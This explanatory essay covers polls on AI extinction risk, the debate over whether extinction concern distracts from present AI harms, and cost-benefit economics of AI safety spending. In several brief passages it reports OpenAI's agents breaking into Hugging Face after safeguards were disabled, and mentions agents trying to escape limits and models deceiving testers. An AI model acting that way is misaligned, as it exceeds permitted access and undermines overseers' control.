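Psychology is more useful when an intuition is the only reason someone gives. Unfamiliar events often feel absurd, so a person who dismisses extinction because it feels that way needs a better reason. The same is true of someone who believes in it because one story felt convincing, since detail makes stories convincing, though either belief may still be correct.

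### Do people dismiss the danger?

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent). Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's copy of the story. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展* ("67 per cent of Americans disagree with Trump's hands-off approach to AI") says this third rated the risk of extinction "high or very high", so ABC's report may have combined two answers.

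A month earlier, on 13 to 15 September, the polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Only about one in five thought the risk small (15 per cent) or non-existent (7 per cent), according to figures from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Those who called destruction almost certain were much more pessimistic than half of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey, who gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability of 10 per cent or less.

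Even more people agree when the question is milder. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is consistent with the 33 per cent in the ABC poll, because someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of extinction could truthfully say both that they are very concerned and that the risk is not high.

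People worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

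These three September polls came soon after Coxon's resignation, so the publicity may have raised the figures. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups have lived through the same advances in AI, so the growing gap suggests that politics has influenced people's answers. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the October poll 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans.

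Answers to such questions may not reflect settled beliefs. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 61 per cent also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". A person could hold both views if, for instance, they feared weapons designed with AI's help, but many respondents had probably never considered the questions together.

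Concern is also common outside the United States. Between 3 and 6 November 2026, the Russian polling group Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that 18 per cent called them definitely justified and 41 per cent mostly justified, while 31 per cent called them exaggerated. The question was about losing control, so the answers don't show how many Russians expect AI to cause deaths.

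### Belief without priority

If most people don't dismiss the danger, it is harder to explain why so few treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, carried out for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

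That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who both thought extinction likely and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought it likely. By the same arithmetic, about two-thirds of the voters who made AI a priority didn't think extinction was likely. They may have cared more about jobs, children or the data centres that companies were building near their homes.

Jain argued that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Other possible reasons are that voters believe nothing they do will make a difference, that they think extinction is likely but centuries away, or that they expect somebody else to deal with it. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those alone reported it, but only one in ten did so when two other people, secretly working for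 the researchers, ignored it.

Campaigners have tested which warnings might persuade people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups of the population.

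This method shows which messages people prefer to others, but not how persuasive any of them is. The extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded many people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message can change a theme's score a lot. Without a message about AI as a therapist, the mental health score would have risen to about zero, meaning that people chose the theme's other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

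Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to something so unlike their own experience. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The explanation about death is particularly doubtful. It draws on experiments in which reminders of death made people defend their own culture more strongly. When 21 laboratories repeated one of the best-known of these experiments for the Many Labs 4 project, they found no such effect.

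They also had to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had moved public opinion. They answer that nuclear war wasn't so remote from people's experience, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. No comparable disaster has yet involved AI. Jain's poll also came before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so it cannot show whether either event changed what voters consider urgent.

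## Does concern about extinction crowd out the harms AI does now?

Many researchers who study how AI affects people today think extinction already gets too much attention. They want governments to deal first with the harms AI systems already cause. Many also claim that talk of extinction makes those harms worse by drawing attention away from them. Which problem deserves priority is partly a moral question, but researchers have begun to test whether concern about extinction reduces concern about present harms.

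### Three harms that have already happened

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image of a man stealing watches worth about $3,800. Police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on such a match alone.

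From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. The program treated applicants without Dutch citizenship as riskier. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program was only part of the cause, because the false accusations began before 2013 and officials demanded full repayment even for small mistakes.

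In September 2023, mothers in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that naked images of their daughters, made with an AI app from ordinary photographs on social media, were circulating among schoolchildren. There were more than 20 victims, the youngest aged 11. A juvenile court later gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation.

These harms have already happened. Estimates of the chance of extinction run from almost zero to near certainty, and there are no past cases to check them against. But extinction would be a far larger harm. Eight billion people is about 300,000 times the number of parents in the Dutch scandal, and being killed is worse than being bankrupted. These three cases are only a tiny sample of present harms, though, and nobody has a complete count.

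Some present harms can be partly repaired. Williams was home within two days, and the Dutch state has paid compensation, though money can't undo a child's years of poverty. The girls in Almendralejo can never be sure that every copy of the images has been deleted. Detroit changed its rules after Williams's arrest, whereas extinction would be permanent and leave nobody to learn from it.

Present harms also fall unevenly. Williams is black, and in 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that many facial-recognition algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The Dutch program singled out foreigners, and the victims in Almendralejo were girls. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people who built the AI. So a rich technology executive has much more personal reason to fear extinction than to fear a false arrest or a demand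 to repay childcare benefit.

Williams could sue Detroit, and Dutch voters could punish their government. After extinction there would be no courts or voters, so people would have to hold companies to account beforehand for the risks they take. Even for present harms, accountability is often incomplete. The Spanish court punished the schoolchildren who made and shared the images, but not the makers of the app.

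### Whose suffering gets attention?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have made the critics' case for years. In March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, they and their co-authors replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They objected that the letter dealt with imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had taken.

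They also mentioned workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Rolling Stone India describes content moderators in Kenya who reported severe trauma, anxiety and depression after classifying accounts of murder, rape and child abuse to help train ChatGPT. Some took home as little as $1.32 an hour. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a related complaint, that rich countries' concern with extinction means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It adds that people should question whether existential risks matter most, without dismissing them entirely.

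Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include discrimination in housing, health care and criminal justice, and workplace software that cheats people of their wages. They call the possibility of extinction imaginary because, they argue, language models produce fluent text without understanding it. But a lack of understanding would not make the models harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not they understood, in Bender and Hanna's sense, what they were doing.

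Critics have continued to make these points since the agents' attack. In October 2026 Gebru told Democracy Now! that technology leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*). She called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. She later told CNN that presenting AI mainly as a national security issue has a similar effect because it can remove decisions from public debate, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

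The language of these warnings can also hide who is responsible. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. In her view, the company simply lacked proper security. This is a good reason to blame OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the next company will be more careful.

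In a 2023 editorial excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the journal Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Nature added that a race to build AI weapons had already begun and could lead to a catastrophic war. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion while others are left out.

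The philosopher Huw Price replied to Nature in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He thought Nature's editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the danger as fearmongering, when a mistake could kill everyone. He also saw no reason to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction, since the same governments will have to deal with both, and their decisions now may limit what they can do later. His reply does not fully answer Nature's second complaint, because executives could still dominate a debate that covered both.

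### Do identified victims come first?

In AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial recognition, argues that AI systems that already do harm are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". Her examples include false criminal suspicion and self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians. She also supports a ban on autonomous weapons and suggests that companies afraid of their own products could choose not to release them, so she does not oppose work to prevent deadly AI.

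Many people feel that victims with names should come before hypothetical ones. A country will spend millions to rescue one trapped miner, even if the same money spent on ventilation would save several miners over the next decade. The miners saved by ventilation are just as real, though nobody can say which of them would otherwise die. If AI killed everyone in 2036, the dead would include people it has already harmed, such as Robert Williams and the girls in Almendralejo.

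A better reason to put identified victims first is that somebody has wronged them. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg owes him compensation, and she can't refuse just because the money would save more lives if spent on mosquito nets. Likewise, the Dutch state owes compensation to the parents it falsely accused, however likely extinction may be. But that duty falls on whoever caused the harm, so it doesn't settle how a charity that has wronged nobody should divide its money between helping those parents and preventing a future disaster.

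Critics also argue that preventing extinction is less urgent than reducing the harms AI does now. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) reasoned that if signatories of the Statement on AI Risk believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be calling for companies to shut down their data centres. Most signatories were not, so they presumably thought the danger was some way off. Lazar and colleagues concluded that governments should give priority to harms they can reduce now, and doubted that anyone who failed to deal with existing harms would manage future ones.

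That last point is persuasive, because a government that cannot stop a tax office from misusing a simple program is unlikely to control a superintelligence. The rest of the argument has weakened as forecast timelines have shortened. Russell's point that some work has to start long before the danger arrives also counts against it.

### The Distraction Argument

None of this shows that talk of extinction actually reduces attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues set out that claim as the Distraction Argument, which starts from the premise that discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:

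- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today. If both premises are true, the discussion must be a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would divert attention from present harms.

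Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth. They think the success of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear. They also doubt that the extinction debate gave executives their influence over policy, since rich industries have long had such influence. Companies that wanted weaker regulation would also take a risk by telling politicians that their products might kill everyone.

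The seven researchers are less convincing when they argue that companies do not steer discussion towards future risks. One of their examples is that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and switched the feature off. But a company can correct an embarrassing product and still encourage lawmakers to worry about future risks instead. One of the seven also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so readers have some reason to check their reasoning themselves.

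Swoboda and colleagues also reject the assumption that attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. Someone who reads about machines escaping control may become more interested in other problems with AI and less interested in unrelated subjects. The researchers conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some distraction. Their conclusion is reasonable given the evidence they consider, but the critics' failure to prove their case doesn't show that no distraction occurs.

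Whether concern about extinction is a distraction also depends partly on whether the danger is real. If it is imaginary, any time a parliament spends on it is wasted, even if that time would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. If it is real, discussing it is no more of a distraction than discussing earthquakes in a city that also has crime. People who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree about where attention has gone.

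### What happens when people read about extinction?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks distracts people from AI's immediate harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

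Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have, and those in the third rated all three. As expected, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

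Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the same headlines distracted people from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If so, people's ratings of these harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
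| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six ratings fell. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the fall just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Most of the increases were also too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was the 0.18-point increase in the first experiment.

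The results are therefore good evidence against a large and consistent distraction effect on readers, but they don't rule out a small one. The paper's title makes a stronger claim. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

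People in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. They are unlikely to have thought a catastrophe for humanity would be no worse than biased decisions or lost jobs, so the scale probably did not measure how many people they thought would suffer. That makes the ratings a poor guide to how people would divide money between the two dangers.

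A few minutes of reading also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction without worrying less about either, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliament has limited days in session. If there is a distraction effect, it may appear in news agendas, budgets and laws without changing what individual readers say they care about.

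### Did laws and budgets change?

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked for signs of this crowding out after extinction became a prominent subject that spring. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Britain's AI safety summit the following month fits the critics' claim better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers. But an international meeting may reasonably concentrate on dangers that cross borders, as climate summits do.

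Grunewald also found that organisations working on present harms could still raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under the foundation's 2021 grant. The foundation also increased its yearly funding for Gebru's institute. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose too.

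Search data cannot show how many people would have looked up algorithmic bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald's review covered only a few months, and foundations may take a year or more to change their priorities. Part of the review's evidence was Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, removing its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models. He wanted less regulation, so concern about extinction did not cause this loss of protection against present harms.

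California offers a better test. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't distract from present harms. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

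Two weeks later Newsom signed laws that require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and let victims of deepfake pornography sue businesses that knowingly help to distribute it. California had therefore passed laws against both extreme risks and present harms within a few weeks, and all three took effect in January 2026. But Newsom vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, because he thought its restrictions on businesses were too broad.

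The European Union's record is less reassuring. Its AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of danger. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties to assess extreme risks from the most capable models took effect that August. Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, policing and welfare benefits, were due in August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

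The EU delayed the rules that would have done most for people like the falsely accused Dutch parents, while the duties on extreme risks went ahead, which is the pattern the critics predicted. But the European Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards were not ready and that businesses needed simpler rules. The law that delayed the rules also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Protections against present harms can therefore be delayed while extinction is in the news, but there is little sign that fear of extinction was the reason.

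### Would ordinary precautions be enough?

Some critics think governments can reduce the extreme risk without studying superintelligence at all. Lazar and colleagues argue that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help will probably be able to do much earlier. Swoboda and colleagues develop this idea into what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" here includes ignorance and poor judgement as well as greed and recklessness. The argument runs as follows:

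1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They already have other good reasons to do this.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as AI takeover.

Much of the argument is right. Better security would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and would also protect medical records from ordinary thieves. But the conclusion does not follow, because people still have to study disaster scenarios to learn which failings matter. Handwashing prevents many infections in a hospital, but the hospital still has to study airborne diseases to learn that it also needs ventilation.

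Swoboda and colleagues also question the first premise. Several research groups might each work carefully on a harmless component, unaware that someone could combine their results into something dangerous. One could call their failure to coordinate another human frailty, but then almost every accident would count as a result of human frailty, and the premise would be trivial.

People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun are both leading experts, but they disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and nobody has found a way to make them agree. If poor judgement is part of the problem, a plan that depends on people's judgement improving is fragile. It would be safer to add protections that still work when somebody makes a mistake.

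### Measures that serve both concerns

Several people on both sides want governments to deal with present and future dangers together. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with present problems could help prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote on behalf of a group of policy researchers that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Audits, incident reporting and liability could reduce both kinds of danger, depending on how governments design them.

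An auditor checking a facial-recognition system would compare its errors across groups of people, while one checking an AI agent would test whether it tries to escape its limits. Both auditors need access to the system, independence from the company that pays them, and the right to publish what they find, so a law that gave auditors all three would help with both kinds of audit. DAIR also wants companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which could help outsiders look for either kind of fault.

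Incident reports let people learn from a failure before it happens again elsewhere. But California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries would exclude Williams's arrest, the Dutch scandal and the images in Almendralejo. A reporting system that served both concerns would have to collect reports of smaller harms as well as near misses such as the Hugging Face attack. It would also need enough staff to find the important reports among thousands of trivial ones.

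Liability makes companies pay for the damage they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. It suits present harms because there is usually a victim who can sue and a company or public body that can pay. It works badly for mass death, since no company could compensate the families of a billion people, and it doesn't work at all for extinction. Governments could partly fill this gap by fining companies for near misses or making them buy insurance before they train a risky model.

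The two concerns do sometimes compete. A researcher who spends a year removing biased material from training data cannot spend that year studying how models deceive their testers. Swoboda and colleagues note that cleaning the data might do nothing to reduce existential risk. Rules that apply only to the largest models do not cover the much smaller systems that misidentify suspects. Publishing a model in full lets independent researchers examine it for bias, but it also lets anyone remove its safeguards.

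The conflict is sharpest over who should be allowed to build advanced AI. Strict licences could keep dangerous models away from careless developers and terrorists, but they would also leave a few large companies in control of the technology. DAIR counts that concentration of power among the harms AI does today.

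## How much is it worth giving up to reduce a small chance of extinction?

Governments and companies have to pay for licences, audits and pauses, and if AI would have helped to cure diseases, some people will die waiting for cures that these measures delay. To compare these losses with a lower chance of extinction, economists usually calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

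### Counting only people alive now

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance that all of them die by one in 1,000. The expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

The figure of 8.2 million lives saved is an average. The measure would save everyone in one case out of 1,000 and make no difference in the rest. Some philosophers distrust such averages when probabilities are tiny, but governments already regulate many risks smaller than one in 1,000.

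People can accept this calculation without caring about future generations. They also don't need to think extinction is likely, because lowering the risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent saves as many lives as lowering it from 5 to 4.9 per cent. But a risk of one in 10,000 cannot fall by one in 1,000, so the argument fails for anyone who thinks the danger is that small.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to compare lives with money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Agencies estimate the value by asking people what they would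 pay to lower their risk, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

The United States has about 340 million people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 1,000 would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth just over $4 trillion. That comes to $11,800 per person, or about 14 per cent of a year's GDP per person.

The result depends on the assumption that the measure lowers the risk by one in 1,000, which nobody can observe. If a safety programme has a one in ten chance of working and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected benefit falls to 34,000 American lives, worth about $400 billion. If it makes companies overconfident, it could cause deaths. The value of a statistical life is also less reliable for large risks, because it comes from what people pay to avoid small ones. Scaling up those payments in proportion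 to the risk implies that the average American would pay $118,000 to avoid a one in 100 chance of death, which is more than most people earn in a year.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how much a government could justify spending, by its usual rules, to reduce the risk of disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Their calculation therefore covers mass death as well as extinction. They used estimates, mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the risk over the next hundred years is 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. If the risk stays constant, these estimates together imply about a 1.85 per cent chance of such a disaster over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within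 ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go on biological threats, for instance on prototype vaccines and on monitoring waste water for new pathogens. Research on AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. They assume that the programme as a whole would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then make cautious assumptions about everything else:

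- a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of Americans, so the programme would save about 181,500 of them in expectation;
- each life is worth $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion;
- the whole benefit arrives after ten years, and discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes the test. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a discount rate of 3 per cent, its benefits would be more than 20 times its cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025.

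They defend the estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That judgement is an intuition, but it can be somewhat too high without changing the result, because on the cautious assumptions the programme's benefits cover its cost if it lowers the risk by one in 1,600.

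The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. To support the spending, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at one in 1,000 would have to believe the research could remove about 1.5 per cent of that risk. Many sceptics could accept this, provided they think researchers know what to work on.

### How much should a country spend on AI alone?

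In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones infers that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades could be justified if it removed most of such a risk.

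He then built a model in which people spend part of their income on safety for ten years before facing a single risk of extinction. In the main version, that risk is 1 per cent. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. The model places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending on safety is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year.

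Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one year, so its percentages are probably much too high.

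*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* still says in the abstract of its published version that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Spending 1 per cent for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 1,200, which is a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. On the draft's main assumptions about what money can achieve, it would remove only about a thirtieth of the risk.

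But those assumptions are guesses too, and the first few billion dollars may reduce the risk far more than the last few billion. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and nobody has tried to spend anything like that on AI safety. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about his work for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

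AI could also make people much richer, and stopping it would mean giving that up. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for that wealth. He imagined an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. He called the risk figures "completely made up" and used them only to show how the trade-off works.

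In the United States a year of life is worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should use the AI. But as they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with a year's consumption. They should stop using it when that ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

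When people should stop using the AI depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 1, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but expose them to a one in three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer, at a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, the cost is 12 per cent from the beginning and they should never switch it on.

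Jones also considered an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in three cases.

| η | Growth of 10 per cent a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

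If η is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify much risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they replace some of the years that people risk losing. The argument for accepting a high risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on medicine, and it requires a huge advance, because halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

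The table compares using AI immediately with never using it. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper by letting people pause to work on safety and allowing the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people can get some of the benefits without taking the full risk.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or roughly 62 million a year. Suppose delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The delay would save 82 million lives in expectation. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every one of the year's deaths, the delay would cost 62 million lives, so it would still be worthwhile. More generally, a one-year delay breaks even when

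cut in extinction risk = share of deaths AI would prevent × 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion

To be worthwhile, a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points if AI would prevent all deaths, or by 0.076 points if it would prevent a tenth of them. We should use the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, even if new medicines take years to test and manufacture, because delaying AI by a year also delays those medicines by a year.

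Counting lives in this way treats everyone's death as an equal loss. Most people who die in a given year are old, and curing one disease might give them another five or ten years, while extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. That is a reason to wait. But Bostrom thinks superintelligence could reverse ageing, in which case a woman of 80 who lived to see it would gain as much as her grandson.

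Bostrom calculates what this would mean for people now alive. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that after a successful launch they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

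(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, and likens humanity to a patient considering dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

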